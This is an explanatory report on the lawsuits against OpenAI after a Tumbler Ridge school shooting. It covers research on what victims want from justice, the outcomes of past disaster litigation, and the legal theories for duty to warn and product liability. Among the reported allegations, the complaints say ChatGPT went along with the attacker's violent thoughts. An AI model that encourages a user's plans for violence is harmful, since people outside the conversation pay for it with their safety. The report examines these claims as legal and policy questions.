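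A ranking can also hide what matters most to a minority. In northern and eastern Syria, Synergy Association's *Justice Through Victims' Eyes* surveyed 201 victims and relatives of victims. Sixty percent chose the return of property as a priority, 57 percent accountability, 51 percent truth and 43 percent compensation. Only 29 percent chose finding out what had happened to missing people, but for the families of the missing, that was what truth meant. The sample was not representative, though the point does not depend on the exact figures. Likewise, the questions that bereaved families in Tumbler Ridge care about most could rank near the bottom of a town-wide poll.

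The evidence on gender is thinner. Most research on sexual violence concerns women, and researchers rarely compare them with men who suffered it. The evidence that institutions overlook women is stronger. Peters and Esala cite studies in Rwanda, Uganda and East Timor suggesting that survivors healed less well where the official process failed to recognise sexual violence. Synergy's interviewees said that women often attended meetings on justice as a formality, without influence on the decisions.

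What survivors want also changes over time. In *Sequencing Justice*, Holder and Daly (2017) followed women who had reported domestic violence through the criminal process. The women had several goals, for themselves, the offender and the community, which emerged in sequence. Holder and Daly call accountability a threshold goal. In South Africa, one researcher surveyed the same victims of apartheid more than once. At first they strongly supported amnesty for perpetrators who met certain conditions, as a practical way to end the conflict. Peters and Esala report that support had fallen several years later, and that many victims felt the amnesties had been unfair and the truth incomplete. A community may therefore accept an agreement at first and come to see it as a bad one years later.

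People who have to live alongside the perpetrators tend to be more forgiving. In Bosnia, those who depended more on members of the other side were more likely to support forgiveness or amnesty, while those who had suffered direct violence and loss leaned toward punishment. Golden (2026) summarises an analysis of data from Liberia's truth commission in which forgiving attitudes were more common than retributive ones. People in Tumbler Ridge do not have to live alongside OpenAI, so this reason to forgive is mostly absent there.

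### When demands conflict

Survivors often distrust money offered on its own. Synergy found that victims may see compensation as an attempt to buy their silence unless the wrongdoer also acknowledges what happened, takes responsibility and guarantees that it will not happen again. Victims objected just as much to symbolic recognition that ignored their material losses. After one of the women Herman interviewed reported a rape, the accused man's father rang her family to ask how much they wanted to forget about it, and her father hung up. Another woman sued the man who raped her and refused to sign a confidentiality agreement because she wanted people to know.

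A third woman settled on the condition that the man who had raped her give 30 dollars to the local rape crisis centre, a reference to the 30 pieces of silver for which Judas betrayed Jesus. He was wealthy, and she could have asked for far more, but for her the payment was a public symbol of guilt. A family that has to pay for decades of nursing care cannot settle for a symbolic sum. The size of a payment does not determine its meaning, but survivors with the greatest needs have the least freedom to turn down a large sum on bad terms.

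Survivors want the truth made public, but public exposure can conflict with their recovery, because they often also want to control when they encounter reminders of what happened. Herman observed that courts take that control away, make survivors answer yes-or-no questions and subject their credibility to attack. In Syria, victims' first condition for taking part in any justice process was confidentiality. An open hearing can hurt the people who have to testify, even if they also want the facts known.

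Communities do not always side with victims. Many of Herman's interviewees found that relatives and neighbours protected the offender or told them to let it go. Peters and Esala mention research in Albania in which communities did further harm because the perpetrators still lived there. Anyone who gives redress to a community as a whole is assuming that its members will treat victims well, which is sometimes false.

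### What people in Tumbler Ridge have asked for

The public statements from Tumbler Ridge touch on all four demands. In April, when seven families sued in California, their lead Canadian lawyer, John Rice, asked what the victims wanted and answered: "Never again should another AI-predicted and facilitated mass-shooting occur." Knight (2026), in *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, also quotes the law firm as saying it would pursue "landmark damage awards", partly because British Columbia's law allows such low damages for the death of a child. These aims are compatible, since a large enough award could push other companies to change. But the lawyers have combined them, and a family might care about only one.

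Cia Edmonds, the mother of the girl with the brain injury, answered Altman's letter of apology with an open letter. She called his apology "empty, soulless" and lacking in human warmth, and asked whether ChatGPT had written it. Her reaction was much like that of the half of Herman's interviewees who distrusted apologies. Altman's letter did acknowledge the failure to alert the police and the town's loss, which is more than most of Herman's interviewees received. But it came after news reports had made the failure public, and from a company her family was already suing.

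The 30 people who sued in September included teachers, students and a principal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They are asking for the truth, in the form of OpenAI's internal documents, and for prevention, in the form of safety measures. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, says they sued because OpenAI walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, The Canadian Press reports. If Eby is right, at least some of the plaintiffs might have accepted an answer outside court. But he is not neutral, because the province plans to join the litigation.

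Lawyers make statements like these for clients who have already decided to sue, and they choose words that will also help the case. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that the new filings brought the total to 37 claims. The town has about 2,400 people, and residents who would rather have a counsellor, a new school or some peace and quiet have no lawyer to say so publicly. The match between the families' statements and the research is therefore encouraging but weak evidence, because lawyers know which requests make victims seem sympathetic.

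### From intended harm to a failure to act

The case for applying this research to AI companies is strongest where it concerns bystanders and institutions. OpenAI discussed the danger and banned the account but did not tell the police, and a survivor might see that as the same kind of failure as the church's. The cases differ in important ways, because the bishops employed the priest and knew he had already abused children, whereas OpenAI had a customer's writing about violence, which might have been fantasy. The survivors Herman met were angry because the institution knew, so how much reason people in Tumbler Ridge have to be angry depends on how much OpenAI knew.

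The April suits allege that OpenAI "did the math" and treated the children's safety as an acceptable risk, and the September suits allege that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. Both allegations make a failure to act seem closer to an intended harm. If the documents support them, the families will probably want serious consequences. If the documents show worried people misjudging a hard case, an explanation and a better rule might matter more to some families than punishment. The families may not know what else to ask for until they have read the documents, which is a good reason to disclose them early.

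Validation probably means something different in Tumbler Ridge than it did for Herman's interviewees, who had to fight to be believed. Much of what they asked for was relief from shame. Here, nobody doubts that the shooting happened or blames the children. But OpenAI disputes its own part in it, so acknowledgment has to come mainly from the company, or from an authority that has examined its conduct, rather than from the town.

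The findings on punishment are the hardest to apply. When Ethiopians said that trials were necessary, they presumably meant criminal trials of people who had killed, raped or tortured. The Tumbler Ridge attacker is dead, and a civil suit cannot send anyone to prison. Some of the anger that survivors would have directed at the attacker during a trial may go toward OpenAI instead. Punishing the company would then feel more urgent to them, but the company would not be more responsible.

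The demand for prevention should carry over more easily. The offender is dead, but OpenAI still runs ChatGPT and decides which users to report, so the demand for safety that Herman heard from survivors applies directly to the company. Residents who lost nobody can share it. The demand for compensation depends more on circumstances. Most houses in Tumbler Ridge are standing and Canada has public health insurance, so there is no reason to expect the Ukrainian figures there. But the most severely injured may be closer to the women Rafferty interviewed, for whom a conviction did not pay for medical care.

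This research is of very little help on diffuse harm. Every study here questioned people who knew that someone had wronged them. A woman who does not know that Grok users made a sexualised image of her cannot rank trials against reparations, and she would first need someone to tell her. Research on why patients sue over medical mistakes covers a situation closer to a company's failure to act, because doctors seldom mean to hurt anyone, but those patients also know that they were hurt.

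The most direct way to find out what Tumbler Ridge wants would be to ask its residents, including those who are not suing. The research gives some guidance on how. Interviewers should be independent of OpenAI, the province and the law firms, and should promise confidentiality. They should ask open questions before offering a list of options, and report the answers of the bereaved and the wounded separately so that the majority's answers do not obscure theirs. They should repeat the interviews after a few years, because the answers will probably have changed.

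## What lawsuits give the people who bring them

People in Tumbler Ridge could not make OpenAI explain its decision just by asking. A civil lawsuit can force a company to hand over records and make its executives answer questions under oath, and a court can order it to pay. No other tool gives a private person as much power over a company. But a lawsuit meets some of the four demands far better than others, and most suits end before a court decides whether anyone did wrong.

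### From complaint to appeal

The Tumbler Ridge families are suing in California, where a case can pass through these stages:

| Stage | Demands it can serve | Where it tends to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | None directly, though survivors get their account on the public record | The defendant denies it |
| Motion to dismiss | Prevention, if the judge rules that such conduct could be unlawful | The judge may find that the defendant owed the plaintiffs no duty |
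| Disclosure of documents | Accountability, because the company has to explain itself | Court orders often keep the documents secret |
| Settlement | Compensation | The company usually admits nothing |
| Trial | All four | Very few cases get this far |
| Appeal | Prevention, if the ruling binds other companies | It can take years and shrink the award |

Even filing a complaint costs money. *Preliminary Damages* (2022), a law review article, quotes a scholar who wrote in 1923 that poverty "blocks a civil litigant's path at every stage of the proceedings". American injury lawyers deal with this by charging contingency fees. They take a share of whatever the client wins, often a third, and nothing if the client loses. *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice* (Helland and Klerman, 2024) found that people in poorer areas of New York City make claims at a higher rate than people in richer ones,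 partly because they suffer more injuries. For large claims the rates were about the same, so poverty probably does not keep the most badly injured people out of court. But a lawyer paid from the damages has little reason to take on a client who mainly wants an explanation or has lost only a little.

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks whether the law would give the plaintiffs a remedy. Suits over a failure to act are vulnerable at this stage because people generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from a third person's violence. Plaintiffs who survive the motion have won a ruling that other companies will notice, but they have not yet proved anything about the defendant.

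The next stage is disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery. Each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Companies have to produce emails that they would never have published, so this is where plaintiffs are most likely to learn what happened. However, judges often sign protective orders that bar plaintiffs from sharing what they find, so a bereaved parent can learn things that they aren't allowed to tell their neighbours. The company can also use disclosure to look into the plaintiffs' private lives.

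About one in 100 civil cases in the US federal courts reaches trial. Trials are public, and a verdict against the company both finds it at fault and has consequences for it. But juries seldom explain their verdicts. They typically answer a list of short questions, such as whether the defendant was negligent and how much the plaintiff lost, so a family that wins may still not know which of its accusations the jury believed.

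### What plaintiffs want and what their lawyers hear

The best-known research on why people sue concerns medical mistakes. For *Why do people sue doctors?* (1994), Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action through five British law firms. Over 70 percent said the injury had seriously affected them, with long-term effects on work, social life and family. Respondents wanted to prevent the same thing from happening to others, to learn how and why it had happened, to get compensation, and to make the staff or organisation account for what they had done. These are the four demands, except that respondents asked for an explanation rather than an acknowledgment.

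People also sued because of how hospitals behaved after an injury. When staff did explain what had happened, patients and relatives found the explanation satisfactory less than 15 percent of the time. The families in Tumbler Ridge learned about the banned account from a newspaper, which may also have pushed them towards suing. But everyone in the survey had already decided to sue, so it cannot show why other people with similar injuries do not.

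Tamara Relis, a legal scholar, studied whether lawyers understand what plaintiffs want from a lawsuit. *Perceptions in Litigation and Mediation* draws on 131 interviews, questionnaires and observations from 64 cases of death or injury in medical care in the Toronto region. The plaintiffs wanted admissions of fault, answers, apologies and assurance that the same thing would not happen again. Wolters Kluwer's *Lawyers Are From Mars, Clients Are From Venus* quotes Relis's finding that these aims "remained invisible to virtually all lawyers" during the cases. The lawyers concentrated on money because courts could award it. They generally wanted to keep the doctors out of mediation sessions, while both plaintiffs and doctors generally wanted the doctors there to talk about what had happened.

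A 2012 review of *Perceptions in Litigation and Mediation* pointed out that Relis could not always interview the plaintiffs and the doctors, and observed only seven sessions. A lawyer who tells a client not to expect a sincere apology may also be giving good advice, since no judge can order one. But the two sides can agree to almost anything in a settlement, and a lawyer who has never asked what the client wants is unlikely to bargain for it.

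Research suggests that people who win lawsuits can still be disappointed. The ABA Journal reports that many plaintiffs in US employment discrimination suits experienced depression, alcoholism and divorce from the stress of litigation. One police officer received a large settlement but left in tears because the officer had wanted the job back. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (1990), a study of 286 personal injury cases by Allan Lind, Robert MacCoun and colleagues, found that plaintiffs and defendants saw trials as fairer than settlements negotiated between their lawyers. The size of the award, the cost and the delay had little to do with how they judged the process. The study did not assign cases to trial or settlement at random, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. Still, the finding fits with survivors of violence saying they want to take part and be heard.

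### The choice after 11 September

People can say they want things that they would not give up money to get. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress set up a fund that paid the families of people killed if they waived the right to sue. The average payment for a death was about $2 million. Around 97 percent of those eligible took the money, and only about 100 lawsuits followed.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor then at the University of Southern California, surveyed and talked to more than 150 of the victims and relatives. Craig (2008) reports in *Choosing Cash or the Courthouse* that people chose the fund mainly to avoid the emotional distress of litigation. They also mentioned the speed of payment, doubts that a suit would achieve anything, and a sense of closure. More than half called the decision difficult. Some worried that the money was meant to keep them quiet, and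 one said, "We got money because they didn't want us to sue."

In *Framing the Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (2008), Hadfield concludes that people who gave up a lawsuit were troubled less by the amount of money than by losing information about what had happened, a public finding of who was responsible, and a part in making sure that something changed. They saw this as part of their duty as citizens. Some who wanted to sue found that few lawyers would take the case, according to Silsby (2008), in *Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse*.

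Many of the 97 percent who took the payment could have cared a great deal about accountability, because they were choosing between a large, certain sum and years of litigation that might bring nothing. Still, very few cared enough to give up about $2 million for a chance at it. Hadfield found participants partly through other victims and relatives, which may have brought in people with unusually strong feelings. She also surveyed only ten of those who sued. Those ten felt that taking money for their losses was wrong, or wanted to see someone punished more than they wanted the money.

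Hadfield proposed letting people take compensation without giving up the right to sue, or creating a forum with a simpler version of a court's powers to demand documents and testimony. Either would have spared families from choosing between compensation and a lawsuit. But preserving the right to sue would make a fund less attractive to the companies it protects.

### What a settlement takes away

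A company that settles usually pays without admitting fault. The plaintiffs drop the case, so no judge or jury rules on what the company did. Many agreements also forbid the plaintiffs to discuss the terms and require them to return or destroy the company's documents. Plaintiffs who sued for a public finding then have money and some knowledge that the public lacks.

In experiments by the legal scholar Gilat Bachar, participants who imagined themselves as plaintiffs were less willing to accept a confidential settlement than a public one, according to a review on the law blog Jotwell. But a larger offer removed much of that preference. Real plaintiffs have more at stake than participants imagining a case, and some need the money urgently, so companies can probably buy secrecy from them at least as easily.

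A secret settlement hurts people outside it, including customers who face the same danger. Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that courts exist to interpret and apply public values as well as to end private quarrels, and that a settlement can bring peace without justice. It seems right to let plaintiffs settle, because it would be cruel to make an injured child wait years for care so that strangers can have a verdict, but that does not justify secrecy. Florida has limited such secrecy since 1990 by barring its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard.

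A company can sometimes try to end a lawsuit by paying, even if the plaintiff wants to continue. US federal courts can declare a case over once the plaintiff has received "complete relief". Bayefsky (2021), in *Remedies and Respect*, asks what that should mean for plaintiffs who want a court to recognise an injury to their dignity. If only money counts, a company could pay in full and never have to answer the accusation. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that an offer the plaintiff has turned down does not end a case, but left open what happens if the defendant actually pays the full amount.

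### Sandy Hook and the right to publish

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Two years later, the families of nine victims sued Remington, which made the rifle. Their case is probably the best argument for suing a company over a mass shooting.

A federal law of 2005 shields gun companies from most suits over crimes that other people commit with their products, with an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on the sale or marketing of guns. A trial judge dismissed the families' case against Remington in 2016. The Connecticut Supreme Court revived it in 2019 by four votes to three, but only on the families' theory that Remington had broken a state law on unfair trade practices by marketing the rifle to civilians for use in military-style attacks. By then more than six years had passed since the shooting,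 and the court had ruled only that the case could go ahead.

Disclosure was unpleasant for the families. In 2021 their lawyers complained that Remington had sent them thousands of irrelevant files, including cartoons and pictures of people riding dirt bikes. Later that year Remington's lawyers demanded the school records of five of the dead children.

The company offered nearly $33 million that summer. In February 2022 the families settled for $73 million, and the agreement let them publish thousands of pages of Remington's internal documents. The Wall Street Journal later drew on such documents to report that the company had wanted its guns in video games to attract young customers. The families therefore got compensation and an explanation that anyone can read and other plaintiffs can use, which is much of what a trial would have given them. Joshua Koskoff, their lead lawyer, later represented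 families from the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in suits against a gun maker, the publisher of the Call of Duty games and Meta.

The result has limits. No court found that Remington's marketing broke the law. Remington had gone bankrupt and sold off its businesses in 2020, so its insurers paid, and nobody who ran the company had to. The families of the other 17 victims were not part of the suit and received nothing from it. The terms also depended on Remington's circumstances, since a company that no longer makes anything has much less reason to protect its secrets than one like OpenAI, which would face the consequences of whatever its documents revealed.

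### Suing for the loss of a community

The families in Connecticut sued over the deaths of their relatives. At Buffalo Creek, the flooded hollow that Erikson studied, lawyers tried to get compensation for the loss of the community too. Gerald Stern, a Washington lawyer, represented about 600 survivors against the Pittston Company, which owned the mine operator and had at first called the flood an act of God. Stern describes the case in *The Buffalo Creek Disaster* (1976).

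The law already allowed compensation for deaths, injuries and lost houses. Many of Stern's clients had suffered none of these losses, or had lost only things worth little money, but they could not sleep and no longer had neighbours to turn to. Stern argued that Pittston's recklessness had caused them "psychic impairment", and the judge was willing to hear such claims even from residents who had been away on the day of the flood. Erikson's findings on collective trauma supported these claims by tying each survivor's distress to the loss of the community.

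Pittston settled for $13.5 million in 1974, shortly before the trial. Each plaintiff received around $13,000 after legal costs. The suit won compensation for a kind of harm that courts had mostly ignored, but only by treating it as about 600 individual injuries. The money could not restore the community the plaintiffs had lost. Most residents of the hollow had not joined the suit and got no share, although they had lost it too. Because Pittston settled, no jury decided whether the loss of a community counts as an injury. West Virginia sued separately for $100 million and settled for $1 million in 1977.

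A court did rule on a similar question after the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989. The spill of at least 11 million gallons of oil disrupted the hunting, fishing and sharing of wild food around which Alaska Native villages had organised their lives. Native plaintiffs could claim for the value of the food they had not harvested, but in 1997 a federal appeals court rejected their claim for the damage to their way of life. Under the law of public nuisance, which covers damage to things the public shares, private people can sue only if their injury differs in kind from everybody else's, which makes widely shared losses harder to bring to court. The court accepted that the spill had affected the plaintiffs' communal life, but reasoned that all Alaskans have a right to live off the land, so the Native plaintiffs had suffered more of the same harm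 as everybody else.

NCAI and AFN, two organisations that represent Native American and Alaska Native communities, later cited research on the cultural harm in a brief to the US Supreme Court. By then the dispute was about punitive damages, the extra money a court can award to punish a defendant.

### Nineteen years in Cordova

The Exxon Valdez case is also the main evidence that suing can hurt plaintiffs and their town. Sociologists repeatedly surveyed Cordova, a fishing town on the Sound, from 1989. It had about 2,350 residents, almost exactly as many as Tumbler Ridge. In *Disaster, Litigation, And The Corrosive Community*, Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004) concluded that being a litigant and the stress of litigation were both prominent sources of psychological stress and of the sense that the spill had damaged the town. In their view, litigation prevents communities from recovering promptly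 from disasters that people cause.

*Long-Term Community Impacts of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Picou and Martin, 2007) brings together surveys of the spill's effects on communities. The surveys used a questionnaire to score, from 0 to 35, how much unwanted thoughts of the spill had troubled each person in the previous week.

| Year | Litigants | Other residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
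| 1992 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 2000 | 14.7 | 6.9 |
| 2006 | 16.2 | 11.3 |

The people who sued were often those who had lost most, so they would have been more stressed than their neighbours even if litigation were harmless. To address this, Marshall, Picou and Schlichtmann (2004), in *Technological Disasters, Litigation Stress, And The Use Of Alternative Dispute Resolution Mechanisms*, compared the effect of being a litigant with that of working in fishing. In 1992 both predicted stress to a similar degree. By 2000 being a litigant predicted it about twice as strongly, and working in fishing no longer predicted it, as would be expected if the lawsuit had replaced the oil as the main source of distress. But the comparison took account only of education, gender, occupation and litigation, and explained 8 percent of the variation in stress in 2000, so it could easily have missed other differences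 between litigants and their neighbours.

The 2006 survey of 372 residents weakens the case further. The gap in stress between litigants and other residents was smaller than in 1991 because the other residents' scores had risen sharply. Once Picou and Martin accounted for financial losses, depression and other factors, being a litigant no longer predicted stress about the spill. A scale of "litigation disruption" did predict it, but two of its three questions asked whether the litigation was a source of stress and whether it brought back unpleasant memories. People in distress would tend to agree with both, so the result partly follows from the way the scale was built. Only 23 percent of those who answered said the litigation was still a source of stress to them and their families, and 55 percent said it rarely bothered them.

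The surveys also can't show that the lawsuit divided the town. In 2006, 64 percent of respondents thought the community was more fragmented than before the spill, but the question was about the spill, not the lawsuit. A study published by the United Nations University notes that Cordova was conflict-ridden before 1989 and that its residents may simply have found new things to quarrel about. It adds that researchers collected more data there than in other towns, which could make Cordova look worse than it was. Some of the new quarrels came from money that went to selected residents in 1989, long before any verdict.

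The history of the Exxon Valdez suit makes it easy to believe that it did some harm. Exxon's lawyers questioned thousands of plaintiffs and demanded their tax returns and business records. They also sought researchers' confidential data, including Picou's. In 1994 a jury awarded about $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon appealed, and over the next 12 years judges cut the award to $4 billion, raised it to $4.5 billion and cut it to $2.5 billion. In 2008, a year after Picou and Martin's report, the US Supreme Court reduced it to about $500 million, or roughly $15,000 per plaintiff on average. Many plaintiffs had died by then. Faegre Drinker, the law firm of Brian O'Neill, a leading lawyer for the plaintiffs, called the outcome a "tragic denial of victims' claims" in its *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Litigation Update* (2011).

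Exxon's appeals removed nine-tenths of the award, so Picou and Martin are wrong to call them mindless and frivolous. But that doesn't mean the plaintiffs should not have sued. Without a lawsuit, the fishermen would still have lost their income, and many would have had no prospect of recovering it. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a suit lasting decades probably adds to the distress of the people in it.

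The Buffalo Creek suit ended in about two years. *Buffalo Creek Survivors in the Second Decade* (1990), by Bonnie Green, Mary Grace and colleagues, compared the mental health of survivors who had sued and survivors who had not, 14 years after the flood. The two groups differed little, though both were in worse mental health than people from a similar community that had not flooded. The longer litigation in Cordova is therefore a plausible reason why suing seems to have done more damage there.

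About 38 percent of the Cordova residents surveyed in 2006 were personally involved in the litigation, while Tumbler Ridge has only 37 claims. A long case would wear down fewer people in Tumbler Ridge, but they might receive awards far larger than anything their neighbours could claim. Picou and Martin worried that even the long-awaited payments in Cordova would cause a "money spill" that divided the town again or paid for people to leave it.

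### Whether the threat of damages prevents harm

Survivors often say they are suing so that it never happens again, and economists have a theory of how that could work. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose better review of dangerous accounts would cost an AI company $10 million a year and prevent one attack every five years that would do $100 million of harm. The review would prevent an average of $20 million of harm a year, so the company should pay for it.

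But the theory works only if the company pays for all the harm. If only the bereaved and the wounded can sue, and they settle for $30 million, the company saves just $6 million a year by preventing attacks, so it would be cheaper to let them happen. Because the company leaves community harm and diffuse harm out of its calculations, damages are a weaker deterrent in cases like Tumbler Ridge than in a car crash with one victim.

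Medicine provides the best tests of whether the threat of being sued makes people more careful, because the rules on suing doctors vary between places and change over time. Michelle Mello, Michael Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), most of which found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), found that preventable injuries to hospital patients became more common in five US states after those states capped damages in the early 2000s. Liability seems to affect doctors in some settings, but much less than the theory predicts. Insurance is probably one reason, since it pays most of the damages whether or not a particular doctor was careful.

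A large company differs from a doctor because it can calculate its risks, may insure itself and can afford to wait. ExxonMobil earned about $45 billion in 2008, so the punitive damages that the Supreme Court approved came to roughly four days' profit. Exxon paid far more than that for the spill, including over $2 billion for the clean-up and about $1 billion in settlements with governments, and it made these payments early. The most important change in the rules also came early. In 1990, four years before the jury's verdict, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on new tankers and raised the limits on shipowners' liability for spills. The spill prompted the law, and the fishermen's suit contributed little to it.

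The same seems to be true of OpenAI so far. Sixteen days after the attack, before any court had considered whether it was liable, the company told Canada's AI minister about its looser criteria for calling the police. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but so may the newspaper reports and the government's anger, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered. Documents from the litigation might reveal this if they include executives' discussions of the legal risk.

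Damages could also discourage companies from looking for warnings. If a company can be sued because its staff saw a warning and did nothing, it can reduce that risk by acting on more warnings or by looking for fewer, and looking for fewer is cheaper. Whether liability makes people safer therefore depends on whether the law penalises companies for failing to look as well as for failing to act on what they saw.

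## The survivors' and families' suits against OpenAI

In March 2026 the girl with the brain injury, her mother and her sister filed the first suit over the Tumbler Ridge attack, suing OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court. They soon withdrew the claim. In April their Vancouver lawyers, working with Edelson PC, an American firm known for suing technology companies, filed again in the federal court in San Francisco.

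The firms filed seven suits that day for five of the people killed and two of the injured, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*. The defendants are OpenAI and Sam Altman. Edelson PC (2026) lists negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability among the claims. battlefordsNOW's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Jay Edelson, the lead American lawyer, said the families would probably seek more than US$1 billion.

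Thirty more suits followed on 2 September. These plaintiffs were in the school but were not shot, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI, Sam Altman face new lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. One of them, the teacher Deidre Rushlow, said staff were haunted by the memory of shielding children with their bodies, The Canadian Press reports.

The September plaintiffs make similar claims and also say who decided against calling the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the company's own investigators and that Altman approved. Rushlow's complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

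Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that politics and public relations played no part. In the statement as Bond quotes it, Kwon does not say who made the decision.

Whether executives overruled OpenAI's own threat experts could affect how much the company has to pay. To win punitive damages in California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, fraud or oppression, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or senior manager must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. A reviewer's mistake in a hard case would probably not meet that test, but a decision by executives to overrule their threat experts might.

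### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The claim about the police is for negligence, so the plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this caused their injuries. The judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury would normally decide the rest.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a jury that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack eight months later. The police already knew the household and had once seized guns there, so the jury would want officers to explain what they would have done after one more report. OpenAI can also argue that the attacker alone chose to kill. Colin Doyle, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, told CBC News that the legal system generally "disfavors" making a company responsible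 for other people's independent actions, according to LMU. But courts make an exception when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that kind of crime, and an attack that follows an ignored warning of violence seems to fit that exception.

The product claim is about how ChatGPT behaved, so it does not depend on what OpenAI's staff knew. In California the maker of a defective product is liable even if it took care, and bystanders can sue as well as buyers. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that its design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second route would suit the families, because OpenAI would have to justify a model that they say went along with violent thoughts.

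Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. Eric Goldman, the law professor who is sceptical of the suits, told NPR that it should not count as one and that the real issue is free speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida took a middle position in a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction would be hard to apply in the Tumbler Ridge suits, because a model that encourages violent thoughts does so in words.

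To prove aiding and abetting, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI knew of the attacker's wrongdoing and gave it substantial help or encouragement. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul by letting the group use their platforms. The companies had treated the group like any other user. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can reply that ChatGPT wrote its own answers to the attacker, whereas Twitter mostly carried what other people had written.

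The plaintiffs will find it harder to prove knowledge. If most of the alleged help came through the second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack, no employee knew about that help at the time. They would then have to argue that a company knows whatever its software has processed, and a court that accepted this would make AI companies responsible for an enormous number of conversations that nobody has read.

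### Whether Tarasoff reaches a chatbot company

The best-known case on the duty to warn also comes from California. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, decided he was rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take further action. Nobody had warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents when Poddar killed her two months later.

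A trial judge dismissed the parents' suit, but the California Supreme Court revived it in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). People generally have no duty to control someone else's behaviour, but the court held that a therapist's special relationship with a patient can create a duty to third parties. When therapists conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, they must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The parents and the university settled, so no jury decided whether the staff had done enough.

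Courts and legislators later narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and did so within a day of his release. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened anyone identifiable. Since 1985 a state law has protected therapists from liability for failing to warn unless a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

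OpenAI relies on these limits in its motion to dismiss, where it denies having the duty of "a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports. It is objecting both that it is not a therapist and that the attacker had not threatened anyone in particular.

The objection that OpenAI is not a therapist is strong but not conclusive. Therapists examine their patients in person, are trained in diagnosis and accept responsibility for their care. OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger, one of hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI had trained people to judge whether a user was dangerous, they had several days of the attacker's writing to go on, and the company could cut the user off. According to Mach (2026), in *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, the first complaint,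 from March, described the attacker using ChatGPT as a "pseudo-therapist". That describes how the attacker used ChatGPT, but OpenAI had not agreed to treat anyone.

The California Supreme Court has recognized more special relationships since *Tarasoff*. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), it held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class, after a student with delusions stabbed another in a chemistry laboratory. But the university had a relationship with the victim, while OpenAI had none with the students in Tumbler Ridge.

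The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI voluntarily took on the duty. In California, people who volunteer to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly if they increase the danger or if someone relies on them. OpenAI chose to screen conversations for threats, and it had a policy on when to call the police. But its screening did not obviously leave Tumbler Ridge in more danger than no screening would have, and nobody there was relying on it.

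The strength of the objection about the target depends on what the attacker wrote. If the conversations pointed to the school, its students were a small group whom the police could easily have found. If they described violence against no one in particular, *Thompson* is a serious obstacle. According to OpenAI's letter to the AI minister, only the looser criteria would have led to a report, so the conversations probably lacked a target, a means or a time, but the missing element may not have been the target.

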